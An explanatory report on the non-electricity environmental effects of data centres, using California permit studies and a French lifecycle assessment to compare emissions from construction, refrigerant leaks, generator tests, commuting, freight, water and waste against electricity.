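# The environmental footprint of AI data centres beyond electricity: construction, water, sewage, land and transport

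## What a data centre's footprint includes and how its parts are compared

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. Most of the computers are servers, which stand in racks the size of a large refrigerator, alongside storage drives and the network equipment that links them. The power these machines draw is called the IT load, and the rest of the site's equipment supports them. Transformers lower the voltage of the electricity from the grid. Batteries supply power for the first moments of a power cut, then generators, usually diesel, take over until grid power returns. Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, so a cooling system must run continuously to move that heat out of the racks and, at most sites, into the outdoor air.

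The International Energy Agency (IEA) distinguishes three types of data centre in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Technology companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft run very large "hyperscale" sites. Colocation and service firms rent out space or computing. Businesses and institutions run "enterprise" data centres for their own use, and these are typically smaller and less efficient. The usual measure of efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its IT equipment uses. The IEA puts the 2025 average at 1.13 for hyperscale sites and 1.89 for enterprise ones. At the average enterprise site, cooling and electrical losses therefore take almost as much electricity as computing.

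Companies now also build sites specifically for AI. Their servers carry accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that perform many calculations at once, and designers pack the chips tightly so that a whole rack works as one computer. A rack from the chipmaker Nvidia's 2020 generation drew about 13 kilowatts (kW). One from its Blackwell generation draws about 130 kW, and the company has announced racks of 600 kW. Liquids carry much more heat than air, so these sites increasingly pipe liquid to the racks to cool them. The chips also start and pause together, which can swing a site's load by tens of megawatts in under a second, so operators install batteries to smooth the load. The IEA examined 21 of these sites in the United States, with planned capacities from 600 megawatts to 5 gigawatts (GW). All but two lie within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, so their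 water use, noise and traffic are usually close to where people live.

### How much electricity data centres use

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of research methods, puts data centres at 1.7% of world electricity demand in 2025 and a projected 3% by 2030. The IEA estimates their demand at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025 and about 950 TWh in 2030. Its 2030 cases range from 833 TWh, if investment and grid connections falter, to 1,008 TWh, if AI spreads faster than expected. Its 2035 cases range from 942 to 1,637 TWh.

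These are modelled numbers, even for the past, because nobody meters the whole industry. The IEA's analysts start from shipments of servers and estimate the average power each one draws as

(P_max − P_idle) × u + P_idle

where P_max is the server's highest draw in operation, P_idle its draw when it does no useful work, and u its utilisation, between 0 and 1. They add storage and network equipment, then multiply by the PUE for each region and type of site. For 2025 that means 352 TWh of IT electricity times an average PUE of 1.38, which gives the 485 TWh. The model also shows why a site's capacity is a poor guide to its consumption. Data centres had 114 GW of installed capacity in 2025 but used, on average, 48% of it.

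AI's share is harder to isolate. The IEA counts "AI-focused" data centres, those with many accelerator-equipped servers. Their electricity use grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to more than triple by 2030, to around 465 TWh. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a slide presentation for the agency (Kauf, 2026), puts the growth of conventional data centres over the same period at 40%. These figures imply that AI-focused sites used roughly 140 TWh in 2025, a little under 30% of the data centre total and about 0.5% of the world's electricity. In 2030 they would account for about half of the data centre total.

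That is a count of sites, not of AI work. Conventional data centres run some AI, and many sites mix both kinds of equipment. The 30% also doesn't apply to other effects. Taking 30% of all data centres' water use as AI's share would assume that AI sites cool their servers the same way as other data centres and buy power from the same kinds of plant.

### Three classes of effect

The environmental effects of a data centre fall into three classes according to what causes them.

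*Non-power effects* are those that do not depend on the electricity the site draws. They include the cement and steel in the building, the manufacture of servers and chips, deliveries, waste, the land under the site, and staff travel and toilet use. Most of them would occur even if the servers sat idle. Chip manufacture uses a great deal of electricity, but it counts as a non-power effect because the factory draws that electricity, not the data centre. Some of these effects are ordinary. For example, Masanet expects staff to use about as much water as the occupants of a comparable office building.

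*Cooling effects* come from removing heat on site. The main one is the evaporation of water in cooling equipment; others are the wastewater left behind and fan noise. These effects grow with the IT load but depend just as much on the design of the cooling system, so two sites of equal power can evaporate very different amounts of water. The electricity for pumps, fans and chillers is already counted in the site's power use, through PUE.

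*Generation effects* come from producing the electricity. Power stations emit carbon dioxide and evaporate water, reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water to the air, and solar farms and mines occupy land. Most of these effects occur far from the data centre, and they change when the grid changes, even if nothing at the site does. They also include exhaust produced on site by backup generators and by the gas turbines that some American developers now put next to their servers.

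A single resource can appear in all three classes. Researchers who study water, including Masanet, distinguish direct use (at the data centre), indirect use (for its electricity) and embodied use (in making things for it). Direct use therefore combines water for washbasins, which depends on the number of staff, with water for cooling towers, which depends on the heat from the servers. Sorting by stage of life has a similar drawback. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) divides AI's direct footprint into manufacturing and infrastructure, operation, and end of life. This suits a study that follows equipment from mine to scrapyard, but it groups cooling water with power use under operation.

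Whether the water and land used to generate a data centre's electricity count as "beyond electricity" depends on the question. There is a good case for treating them as part of electricity, because saving a kilowatt-hour avoids the water and land used to produce it, whether at a data centre or a steelworks, so these effects are not specific to data centres. But people usually judge electricity use by kilowatt-hours or carbon, and neither measure includes water or land. If a site switches from gas power to solar, its carbon emissions fall but its land use rises, and a reader who saw only the carbon figures would miss the extra land.

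Power-station water can be counted either with a data centre's electricity or with its cooling water, as long as the two methods are not mixed. Analysts should count it with electricity when comparing the effects of a site's own cooling and its power supply, and add it to the cooling water when calculating the total water the site depends on. Counting it on both sides inflates the total, and leaving it out without saying so can make a site with dry cooling appear to need almost no water. Study design strongly affects the results. In a US case study, Masanet applied the different designs that researchers had used and got answers roughly 24-fold apart.

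### Lifecycle assessment

Lifecycle assessment (LCA) is the standard method for comparing the environmental effects of construction, manufacture and operation. It counts a product's effects from raw materials to disposal. Analysts have to settle many details before two assessments can be compared. In France, the environment agency ADEME and two research institutes have published rules for data centres and cloud services in the *Product Category Rule for cloud services and data centre IT hosting services* (2023).

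A small example, with invented round numbers, shows the steps. Suppose an analyst wants to know the climate effect of running a server.

The analyst first chooses a *functional unit*, the amount of service for which every effect is calculated. Here it is one server running for one year. The choice can change the result of a comparison. A newer server may use twice as much electricity as an older one but do five times the work, so it looks worse per server and better per task.

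The next step is to set the *system boundary*, the list of what counts. Here it includes the manufacture of the server, the server's share of the building, and the electricity. It excludes commuting, disposal and the network that connects users to the site. Leaving out an item like these amounts to guessing that it is small, and the guess may be wrong.

The analyst then picks the *impact categories*, each with its own unit. Climate change is measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (tCO2e), which puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. Other categories include water use, land use, mineral depletion and toxicity. A full LCA reports several, and a server can do well in one and badly in another.

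Last, the analyst spreads one-off emissions over time. Say that making the server released 2 tCO2e and that it lasts five years: each year carries 0.4. Its share of the building released 1 tCO2e and the building lasts 20 years, so each year carries 0.05. The server draws 0.5 kW on average, which comes to 4,380 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, or 5,256 kWh at a PUE of 1.2. The result then depends on the grid:

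| Emissions per server per year | Grid at 400 g CO2e per kWh | Grid at 40 g CO2e per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Making the server | 0.40 t | 0.40 t |
| Share of the building | 0.05 t | 0.05 t |
| Electricity | 2.10 t | 0.21 t |
| Total | 2.55 t | 0.66 t |
| Server and building as share of total | 18% | 68% |

The server and the building are the same in both columns, so their share rises from 18% to 68% only because the electricity is cleaner. If the operator replaces the server after three years instead of five, the 18% becomes 25%. A percentage for "construction and hardware" therefore means little unless the reader knows which grid and lifetimes were used to calculate it.

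The upper two rows show *embodied emissions*, the greenhouse gases from making, transporting, installing, replacing and disposing of buildings and equipment. The electricity row shows *operational emissions*, which come from running the site. Most operational emissions come from generating electricity, but they also include emissions from fuel burned in backup generators and refrigerant leaking from chillers.

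### Scopes, and two ways to count electricity

Companies group the emissions they report by who controls the source. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard most large firms follow, *scope 1* covers emissions from things a company owns or controls, which for a data centre operator are mostly generators and refrigerant leaks. *Scope 2* covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat or cooling it buys. *Scope 3* covers all other emissions along its chain of suppliers and customers, including those from cement, chips, freight and commuting.

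Most embodied emissions fall in scope 3, which also includes emissions that are not embodied, such as those from employees' commutes. The scopes do not match the three classes of effect either. If an operator stops buying gas-fired power from the grid and burns gas in its own turbines instead, the emissions move from scope 2 to scope 1 but stay in the same class.

Company accounts can distort comparisons of construction with electricity in two further ways. First, a cement works reports its emissions as scope 1, and the data centre company that buys the cement reports them again as scope 3, so adding up the full totals of many companies counts some tonnes several times. Second, under the Protocol, companies report the embodied emissions of a new building or server in the year they acquire it instead of spreading them over its life. A company that is building rapidly will therefore show a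 much higher embodied share than an LCA of the same buildings would.

The two methods of calculating scope 2 emissions can give very different results for the same site. *Location-based* accounting multiplies the electricity used by the average emissions of the local grid. *Market-based* accounting is based on the contracts the buyer holds. Suppose the operator in the example uses the dirtier grid but has contracted for 5,256 kWh of wind power a year. Its electricity emissions are still 2.10 tonnes by the location-based method, but zero by the market-based method. Under the market-based method, the server and the building then make up 100% of the total, although their own emissions have not changed.

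The gap matters in practice because data centre companies sign many such contracts. According to the IEA, their renewable power purchase agreements (long-term contracts with a wind or solar farm, for instance) cover electricity equal to almost half the sector's current consumption. The contracts can help new plants get built, which is the best argument for giving buyers credit. But the IEA notes that the contracted plant may be far away and may not be generating when the servers need power, so gas or coal plants often supply it instead. Google and Microsoft aim to match their use with low-emissions electricity hour by hour by 2030, which would reduce the mismatch in timing. The location-based view is the safer starting point for working out what a site physically causes, especially which power stations evaporate water to supply it.

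Data centres' operational emissions matter at world scale but are a small share of the total. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects that these emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

### What can be added up

Carbon dioxide stays in the air long enough to mix throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne from a chip factory in Taiwan warms the planet as much as a tonne from a power station in Virginia. Analysts convert other greenhouse gases to a carbon dioxide equivalent, usually using their warming effect over 100 years relative to carbon dioxide. They can then add emissions from cement, commuting and electricity into one total.

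Water has no such common pool, so the harm from using it depends on where and when it is taken. A thousand litres drawn from a full river in a wet winter may harm nobody, but the same amount drawn from a shrinking aquifer in August may take water that farms and households need. Masanet notes that many American data centres stand in water-stressed regions, which a national total in litres cannot show. Some analysts multiply each litre by a local scarcity factor and add up the results. This is an improvement, but the total depends on which factors they choose, and an annual factor still hides a week of shortage in summer.

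Land areas are similarly hard to compare. A hectare of old car park is not equivalent to a hectare of wetland, and a solar farm that sheep can graze under uses land differently from a concrete slab. Noise levels cannot simply be added together. Decibels are logarithmic, so two equally loud fans side by side are about 3 decibels louder than one, and the noise from data centres in different towns does not combine at all. The relevant measure is how loud each data centre is at the nearest bedroom window, and at what time of day.

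## Commuting, freight, waste and backup generators at one permitted site

Planning papers for a single building are the best place to find a data centre's minor effects, and California's are unusually detailed. The state's energy agency licenses every fuel-burning power station of 50 megawatts (MW) or more, and a large data centre's backup generators together count as one. A developer with 50 to 100 MW of generators can ask for an exemption, but the agency must first study the whole project, not only the generators.

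The California Energy Commission's *CA3 Backup Generating Facility Draft Environmental Impact Report* (2022) covers CA3, a four-storey building in Santa Clara that the developer Vantage planned to fill with other companies' servers. The site can draw up to 96 MW and has 44 diesel generators. It is not an AI data centre. Its racks average 8.3 kW, compared with about 130 kW for one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks. The Commission published the final report two months later. The regional air district later issued permits for the diesel generators, according to CEQAnet's *SCH Number 2021080438*, the project's entry in a state register.

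The draft lists greenhouse gas emissions from generator tests in one table and other emissions in a normal year in another. The table below combines them, adds construction, and compares each line with the emissions from electricity. The last two columns each change only one assumption about the electricity.

| Source | tCO2e a year | Share of electricity | Share on the average US grid of 2019 | Share at 48% of full load |
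|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 106,596 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Generator tests | 3,387 | 3.2% | 1.0% | 6.6% |
| Waste | 284 | 0.27% | 0.08% | 0.56% |
| Refrigerant leaks | 253 | 0.24% | 0.07% | 0.49% |
| Vehicle trips | 248 | 0.23% | 0.07% | 0.48% |
| Building work (974 t once, over 20 years) | 49 | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| Water supply and sewage treatment | 2 | 0.002% | 0.001% | 0.004% |

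Waste, refrigerant, vehicles and water together come to 787 tonnes, or 0.7% of the electricity figure. Generator tests raise that to 3.9%.

### Vehicles

The figure for vehicles assumes far more trips than the site's staffing plan implies. Vantage's traffic consultants estimated 467 one-way trips a day by multiplying 472,180 square feet by a standard rate from an Institute of Transportation Engineers manual, 0.99 trips per 1,000 square feet of data centre. But according to the same chapter, only 33 to 35 people would be on site each day: 14 operators over three shifts, 5 security guards, 2 janitors, 10 to 12 employees of the tenants, and 2 visitors. If they all drive in and out, they make about 70 trips. Deliveries and workers in rented offices would add some, but are unlikely to account for the other 400.

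The consultants also estimated that each worker would drive 15.53 miles a day, which provides a separate check on the figure in the table. If 35 people drove that far every day of the year, at an assumed 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per mile, they would emit about 80 tonnes. That is a third of the table's figure and less than 0.1% of the emissions from electricity.

Even at 467 trips a day, CA3 would generate 658 fewer than the estimated 1,125 from the commercial buildings it replaces. The difference arises because machines fill most of the building, with about one person on site for every 13,500 square feet. Vantage sensibly did not count this reduction in its emissions estimate, since people would still commute to the displaced businesses if they moved across town.

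Santa Clara limits the average distance driven per worker. The limit was 14.14 miles a day, 15% below the county average, and Vantage's CA3 data centre exceeded it. Vantage proposed a week of four ten-hour days, which brings the average down to 13.20 miles. For 35 workers, that saves only about 80 miles of driving a day in total.

### Water and waste

The 2 tonnes for water come from the electricity that utilities use to pump water to the site and treat its wastewater. The figure is small because CA3 has air-cooled chillers, which release heat into the air. The site would need about 2.8 acre-feet (3.5 million litres) of water a year, less than the 3.2 acre-feet that the previous occupants used. The chillers have pads that wet the incoming air, so cooling may use some water, but a site that relies on evaporative cooling needs far more water pumped and treated.

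The draft's maximum wastewater figure for CA3, 144,000 gallons a day, is about 80 times the drinking water the site would take in. Vantage gave no estimate, so California Energy Commission staff took the figure from comparable data centres. It is useful as a cautious test of whether the sewage plant has enough capacity, but it is not a reliable estimate of the site's discharge.

The waste line covers gases from rubbish decomposing in landfill. Vantage used the state's standard rates for different kinds of building to estimate that CA3 would produce 6,674 pounds of rubbish a day, or about 190 pounds for each of 35 people. New servers arrive in a lot of packaging, but not every day, so this figure is probably much too high. If the emissions estimate is based on similar rates, it is too high as well. Discarded servers add very little to these emissions because metal does not decompose in landfill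 as organic waste does.

### Refrigerant leaks

Chillers move heat with a refrigerant, a fluid that evaporates and condenses in a closed loop, and some of it escapes. CA3's 48 chillers each hold 811.4 pounds of R-134a, which warms the climate 1,430 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Staff assumed that 1% leaks each year:

48 × 811.4 lb × 1% = 389 lb of refrigerant, or about 253 tCO2e

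The 1% leak rate is the manufacturer's worst case "barring unpredictable catastrophes", and the estimate depends on it. California allows leaks of up to 10% a year, which would mean 2,526 tonnes, or 2.4% of the electricity figure. If a single chiller lost its whole charge, it would release about 526 tonnes, twice the table's figure for all 48 chillers. Of the small items in the table, this estimate could be the furthest off, though good maintenance can keep the leaks small.

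### Generator tests

Operators have to run backup generators regularly to be sure they will start. Vantage assumes in its estimate that all 44 engines run at full load for 35 hours a year, a total of 1,540 engine-hours at about 2.2 tonnes each.

Actual tests are much lighter. The monthly test lasts up to 15 minutes with no load on the engine, and only the annual test builds up to full power. Earlier applicants told the California Energy Commission that testing would rarely exceed 12 hours a year. Twelve hours would emit about 1,160 tonnes, or 1.1% of the emissions from electricity. Vantage's own ceiling in the draft's energy chapter was 50 hours, or about 4,840 tonnes.

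The number of testing hours mattered because the air district was about to lower its threshold for such equipment from 10,000 tonnes a year to 2,000. Staff proposed that CA3 meet whichever threshold applied when it got its permit, and calculated that 20 hours of testing would emit 1,935 tonnes. They also proposed that renewable diesel make up 44% of the generators' fuel by the end of 2024 and all of it by 2045. The switch cuts carbon dioxide at the exhaust by only 3 to 4%, because most of the saving comes earlier in the fuel's life. Over the whole fuel cycle, staff estimated that it would cut emissions from the same 35 hours of tests from 3,387 tonnes to 1,107.

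Neither table includes emissions from running the generators during power cuts. The diesel generators emit about 0.8 tonnes of greenhouse gases per megawatt-hour (MWh), roughly six times as much as the local utility. A 24-hour power cut at full load would add about 1,800 tonnes, more than a year of testing at 12 hours per engine. Staff expected power cuts to be rare and short.

For neighbours, air pollution from the generators matters more than carbon emissions. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles at ground level, though CA3 would run only one engine at a time during tests. *An Assessment of California Data Centers’ Environmental and Public Health Impacts*, produced for Next 10 by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, estimates that the health costs of the state's data centres rose from $45 million in 2019 to $155 million in 2023. The largest part came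 from power stations, not on-site generators. The statewide total gives little indication of air quality on a street beside a yard of 44 engines.

### How far the electricity figure can move

All the percentages above depend on the electricity figure, which has more room for error than any of the others. Staff multiplied the maximum load of 96 MW by the 8,760 hours in a year to get 840,960 MWh. They then multiplied that by 277 pounds of carbon dioxide per MWh, the rate that the city's utility, Silicon Valley Power, had predicted for 2025. The result is about 105,700 tonnes, and small allowances for methane and nitrous oxide bring it to 106,596.

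The 277 pounds per MWh is low by American standards. Next 10 reports that in 2019 California's data centres emitted 48% of what they would have emitted on average American electricity. Its totals for that year, 1.24 million short tons from 5.54 TWh, equal about 448 pounds per MWh for California, which implies about 924 for the country. At that national rate, CA3's electricity would emit about 352,000 tonnes, and the other lines' shares of the total would fall by more than two-thirds. The American grid has become cleaner since 2019, so a present-day comparison would fall between the two columns.

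The assumption of full load, by contrast, overstates electricity's share of emissions, since Vantage had found that its tenants do not use all the capacity they lease. At 48% of capacity, the IEA's world average, CA3's electricity emissions fall to about 51,000 tonnes and the share from every other source roughly doubles, though commuting still accounts for less than half a percent.

Carbon-free power makes a much bigger difference. Silicon Valley Power sold about 3.5 million MWh in 2020, so this building at full load would increase its sales by almost a quarter. California Energy Commission staff concluded that the utility's compliance with state climate law was not enough for a customer of that size. They proposed that Vantage either join the utility's programme for 100% carbon-free electricity or buy equivalent carbon offsets.

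Under market-based accounting, electricity emissions then drop to zero and 4,174 tonnes a year remain, although offsets would leave the location-based figure unchanged. Generator tests account for 81% of the remainder, waste for 7%, and refrigerant leaks and vehicles for 6% each. This ranking could change, because 20 hours of testing on renewable diesel alone would cut generator emissions to about 630 tonnes, and refrigerant leaks at the legal limit would easily exceed that. Neither table includes emissions from making the building's materials and servers, which would probably outweigh all of these.

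### A second site in San José

The California Energy Commission's *San Jose Data Center Draft Environmental Impact Report* (2021) applies much the same method to a Microsoft project with a maximum load of 99 MW. Staff estimated emissions from its electricity use at 81,035 tonnes a year. This is lower than CA3's figure, although the load is slightly higher, because they used a cleaner electricity supply, with emissions of 206 pounds per MWh.

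| Share of the site's electricity emissions | CA3 | San José |
|---|---|---|
| Generators, tests only | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Gas heating | no line | 0.69% |
| Water supply and sewage treatment | 0.002% | 0.63% |
| Vehicle trips | 0.23% | 0.56% |
| Refrigerant leaks | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Waste | 0.27% | 0.31% |
| Building work, one-off | 0.9% | 4.7% |

The broad result still holds, with no yearly item except the generators reaching 1%. But some of the agreement is accidental. The estimates of refrigerant emissions are nearly equal, at 253 and 264 tonnes, although the San José equipment holds only 1,396 pounds of refrigerant and CA3's holds almost 39,000. Microsoft's consultants assumed that 20% leaks each year, while Vantage's assumed 1%. At 20%, CA3's refrigerant emissions would be about 5,000 tonnes a year, making them its second-largest source. The waste estimates both come to about 0.6 kg per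 square foot, and may agree because both sets of consultants used standard rates for floor area.

The water line is 514 tonnes at San José and 2 tonnes at CA3, a more than 250-fold difference. Much of the gap is probably due to San José's adiabatic condensers, which wet the air to cool it. San José's estimate includes gas heating, but CA3's omits it, although CA3 also planned to heat its offices with gas. The city of San José has since banned gas in most new buildings, so Microsoft would probably have to use electric heating. Vehicles count for more at San José because the estimate there assumes about 100 employees and 30 vendor trips a day.

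The largest difference is in what the generators are for. Microsoft planned 224 small gas engines and wanted to run them for up to 500 hours a year to relieve the grid when power is short, plus 9 hours of tests. At 509 hours, they and two small diesels would emit 33,577 tonnes, or 41% of the electricity figure. The tests alone would account for about 650 tonnes. Actual emissions would probably be much closer to the lower number, because the utility never called on customers in its programme for more than 28 hours in any year from 2009 to 2021. With 28 hours of grid support, the total would be about 2,500 tonnes, or 3% of the electricity figure.

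Those engines emit about seven times as much per MWh as the average supply staff assumed. In a shortage, however, the grid's last reserves are usually gas plants too, so the net increase would be smaller. Either way, generators are no longer a minor source of emissions once they supply the grid as well as providing backup.

Generator tests give a similar result at a third Californian site, a 99 MW complex that the data centre company Equinix is building across the street from homes in San José, according to the news outlet Capital & Main. Chico News & Review's *As California AI data centers grow, so does dirty energy* reports that the state's review compared 20 hours of generator tests there to the annual emissions of 428 cars, and the site's grid power to those of 18,902 cars. Emissions from the tests are therefore 2.3% of those from the grid power, against 1.8% for 20 hours of tests at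 CA3.

### Construction traffic, and a campus ten times larger

A data centre brings more people to its site during construction than during operation. CA3's builders expected an average of about 90 workers a day over two phases. One phase would peak at about 150 workers and the other at 200, so the traffic estimate uses the midpoint, 175. At 3.05 one-way trips per worker, a rate for light industry, the workforce would make 275 trips on an average day and 534 at the peak, compared with perhaps 70 a day once the servers are running. If the builders could not reuse the soil they dug up, about 25 trucks a day would haul it away. The most direct effect on other drivers was the closure of one lane of a four-lane street while crews laid a pipe for recycled water.

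The resulting emissions, 974 tonnes at CA3 and 3,800 at San José, cover fuel for machinery, trucks and workers' cars, but not the cement and steel. San José's figure is almost four times as high for a smaller pair of buildings. It includes laying pipes and cables outside the site, and Microsoft's consultants assumed that the builders would do nothing to save fuel. The San José land was also largely undeveloped, and Microsoft would have to build a new street, a junction with traffic lights and a raised median to control speeds. CA3 replaced existing buildings on a street that already had most of what it needed.

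AI campuses are much larger than CA3. If the workforce grew in proportion to power, a 1 GW campus would need about 940 builders making roughly 2,900 one-way trips on an average day, and 1,800 builders making 5,600 trips at the peak. This is a rough estimate scaled from one building. Building several halls at once to save time would raise the peak, while repeating the same design can save labour. The effect of the traffic depends on the local roads. CA3's builders could live anywhere in the Bay Area and arrive by a four-lane street before rush hour. By the same scaling, a 1 GW campus on a two-lane country road would add thousands of vehicles a day for years, and many of its workers would need temporary housing.

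Size alone makes little difference to how these emissions compare with those from electricity, because both grow together. Density matters more. An AI site uses more power per square foot, so waste and floor-area-based estimates of trips are smaller relative to its electricity use. Staff numbers also need not rise tenfold when power does. Generator testing, however, grows with the load if the campus has diesel backup for all of it. At CA3's ratio of engines to power, a 1 GW campus would need about 460 engines.

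### Freight of equipment

The vehicle line includes road deliveries to CA3, but it averages only 1.5 kg of emissions per trip, so it clearly leaves out the servers' journey from the factory. Emissions from that journey count as embodied and depend almost entirely on whether the equipment is shipped by air.

A rough calculation shows the range of freight emissions. CA3's 96 MW would leave about 66 MW for computing on the hottest day, enough for about 8,000 racks at 8.3 kW each. The assumptions are that a full rack weighs one tonne, travels 10,000 km from an Asian factory and stays in use for five years, and that emissions per tonne-kilometre are 0.6 kg CO2e by air and 0.015 kg by container ship.

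| | Emissions of one full delivery | Per year of use | Share of CA3's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by air | 48,000 t | 9,600 t | 9% |
| All by sea | 1,200 t | 240 t | 0.2% |

Freight has about as small a footprint as commuting if it goes by sea, but a larger one than generator tests, waste, refrigerant and vehicles combined if it goes by air. These are assumed values, and real supply chains mix sea and air freight. If a company assembles its racks in North America, only the chips and other parts need to cross the ocean, and the heavy frames go by truck.

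AI equipment weighs more per rack but much less per kilowatt. About 500 racks of 130 kW would use the same 66 MW. If each rack weighed 1.5 tonnes, flying them all the same distance would emit about 4,500 tonnes, or 900 tonnes a year over five years. That is 0.8% of the emissions from the electricity, or 1.4% if the operator replaced the racks after three years.

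## Cement, steel and the building

The permit studies for CA3 and San José leave out the emissions from making concrete and steel, which are released at kilns and steelworks far from the sites.

### From limestone to concrete

Concrete is sand and gravel bound together by cement. Cement starts as limestone, which is mostly calcium carbonate. Manufacturers combine it with materials that supply silica, alumina and iron, as USGS's *Cement Statistics and Information* describes, and heat the mixture in a rotary kiln, a long, slowly turning steel tube that reaches about 1,450°C. As the limestone heats up, it breaks down into lime and carbon dioxide:

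CaCO3 → CaO + CO2

100 tonnes of calcium carbonate become 56 tonnes of lime and 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The lime reacts with the other ingredients to form hard lumps called clinker. Grinding the clinker with a little gypsum makes cement. Builders mix the cement with water, sand and gravel, and the cement reacts with the water and hardens.

Clinker is about 65% lime, so making a tonne of it releases roughly half a tonne of carbon dioxide from the limestone alone. Kiln fuel and electricity for grinding add most of the rest, and *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) puts the total at about 0.9 tonnes per tonne of cement. More than half of that total would remain even if the kiln ran on wind power, which is why cement is harder to clean up than electricity.

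Cement makes up only about a tenth of concrete by weight, so concrete's emissions per tonne are low, but builders use a lot of it. The Texas assessment estimates that a 10 MW data centre needs 5,000 to 10,000 cubic metres of concrete, which produces 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes of emissions. That is 0.2 tonnes per cubic metre, which implies that each cubic metre contains about 220 kg of cement. Stronger mixes contain more cement and emit more.

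Making a tonne of steel emits about 1.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In a blast furnace, carbon from coke removes the oxygen from iron ore and leaves as carbon dioxide. Melting scrap in an electric furnace emits much less, so a beam's emissions depend on where the builder bought it. The same 10 MW site would need 500 to 1,000 tonnes of structural steel, emitting 950 to 1,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is about as much as the concrete emits, though the steel weighs only about one twenty-fourth as much.

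Cement plants and steel mills also emit dust, nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, but the people who breathe these pollutants live near the plants and mills, not near the data centre.

### The shell and the plant inside it

The most detailed public figures for a single building come from *Data centers Mesurer l’impact pour mieux agir*, a lifecycle assessment by the operator Data4 and the consultancy APL Data Center, published in January 2026. It covers DC19, a data centre at Marcoussis, south of Paris, that opened in 2023. The building has a floor area of 4,278 square metres and can supply 5 MW to its customers' servers. It contains about 5,200 cubic metres of concrete and 500 tonnes of steel.

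At the Texas assessment's rates, that concrete and steel would emit about 1,990 tonnes. Data4 and APL's own figure for the foundations and load-bearing structure is 2,292 tonnes, which is close for such a rough check. They estimated the following emissions from making everything in the building except the computers:

| Part | tCO2e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Load-bearing structure | 1,715 | 32% |
| Foundations | 577 | 11% |
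| Outer envelope and interior | 220 | 4% |
| Backup generators, batteries and their power electronics | 983 | 18% |
| Electrical supply | 922 | 17% |
| Cooling for the servers | 829 | 15% |
| Other ventilation and air conditioning | 108 | 2% |
| Total | 5,353 | 100% |

The shell (the first three rows) accounts for 47% of these emissions. The cooling and electrical plant accounts for the other 53%, so more than half would remain even if the shell's concrete and steel were carbon-free.

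Other sources put the plant's share higher. *The true carbon cost of data centres*, in HVAC&R News, reports findings from the Materials and Embodied Carbon Leaders' Alliance, an Australian industry group. Services such as cooling, wiring and pipes account for about 14% of the embodied carbon in most buildings at completion, but up to 60% in data centres, and up to 90% over a data centre's whole life. *Circular thinking for data centres*, by the engineering firm Arup, gives a maximum of 88%.

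Replacement explains part of the gap, because chillers and batteries wear out while concrete can stay in place for decades. Data4 and APL counted new batteries every eight years and refrigerant to replace leaks, but in effect assumed that the chillers and generators last 20 years. This puts the plant's lifetime share at about 58%. If Data4 had to replace all the plant once, the share would be close to 70%. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) uses an estimate of 1,829 tonnes to build 1 MW of data centre, rising to 2,400 after 20 years of maintenance and replacements. Data4 and APL's equivalent figures are 1,318 and about 1,430 tonnes.

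The Texas assessment attributes 70 to 85% of construction emissions to concrete and steel, which appears to contradict the findings above. But its list of materials runs from concrete to copper wiring and excludes chillers and generators, which makes the building shell appear to be the main source of emissions.

Power density also changes the split between shell and plant emissions, particularly for AI. Suppose an operator fitted five times as much computing into the Marcoussis shell, with five times as much cooling and electrical plant. The shell's emissions per megawatt would fall from about 500 tonnes to 100, while the plant's would stay near 570, raising the plant's share to 85%. This is a simplification, because dense racks are heavy and may need stronger floors, and the extra plant needs space. The data centre company AirTrunk measures embodied carbon per kilowatt of IT capacity, while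 some other developers measure it per square metre of data hall. A dense AI building will tend to look good per kilowatt and bad per square metre.

According to the Australian alliance, cooling data centres without water usually takes more chillers, coils and pipework, so it raises embodied carbon as well as electricity use.

Data4 and APL assessed how much each part of a data centre depletes scarce minerals. The shell accounted for only 1% of the total from manufacturing and electrical supply for 63%, largely because of the copper and aluminium in 30 km of cable and in the distribution boards.

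### Does building emit as much as running?

Data4's *What does a data center's life cycle look like?*, an English summary of the study, puts the site's footprint at 12.6 kilotonnes over 20 years, with 48% from operation and 39% from construction. On these figures, building a data centre appears to emit nearly as much as running it. Adding transport and site work to manufacturing brings construction level with operation, at 6,592 tonnes each.

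The arithmetic is right, but "operation" here does not include the computers. Data4's customers own the servers, so Data4 and APL left out both the servers' manufacture and the electricity they use. They counted only the electricity for cooling, electrical losses and lighting, plus diesel for generator tests and leaking refrigerant. This boundary follows the French rules for hosting services and suits the study's purpose, which was to help Data4 design better buildings. But since a data centre exists to run servers, a study that excludes them is a poor basis for comparing the footprint of building one with that of running it.

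Data4 and APL also used market-based accounting, assuming renewable electricity in line with Data4's purchasing contracts. Electricity accounts for about 4,870 tonnes of their total, spread over 147,160 MWh, or 33 g per kWh. France's average grid is also very clean, but *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) puts its emissions at 58 g per kWh, nearly twice as much.

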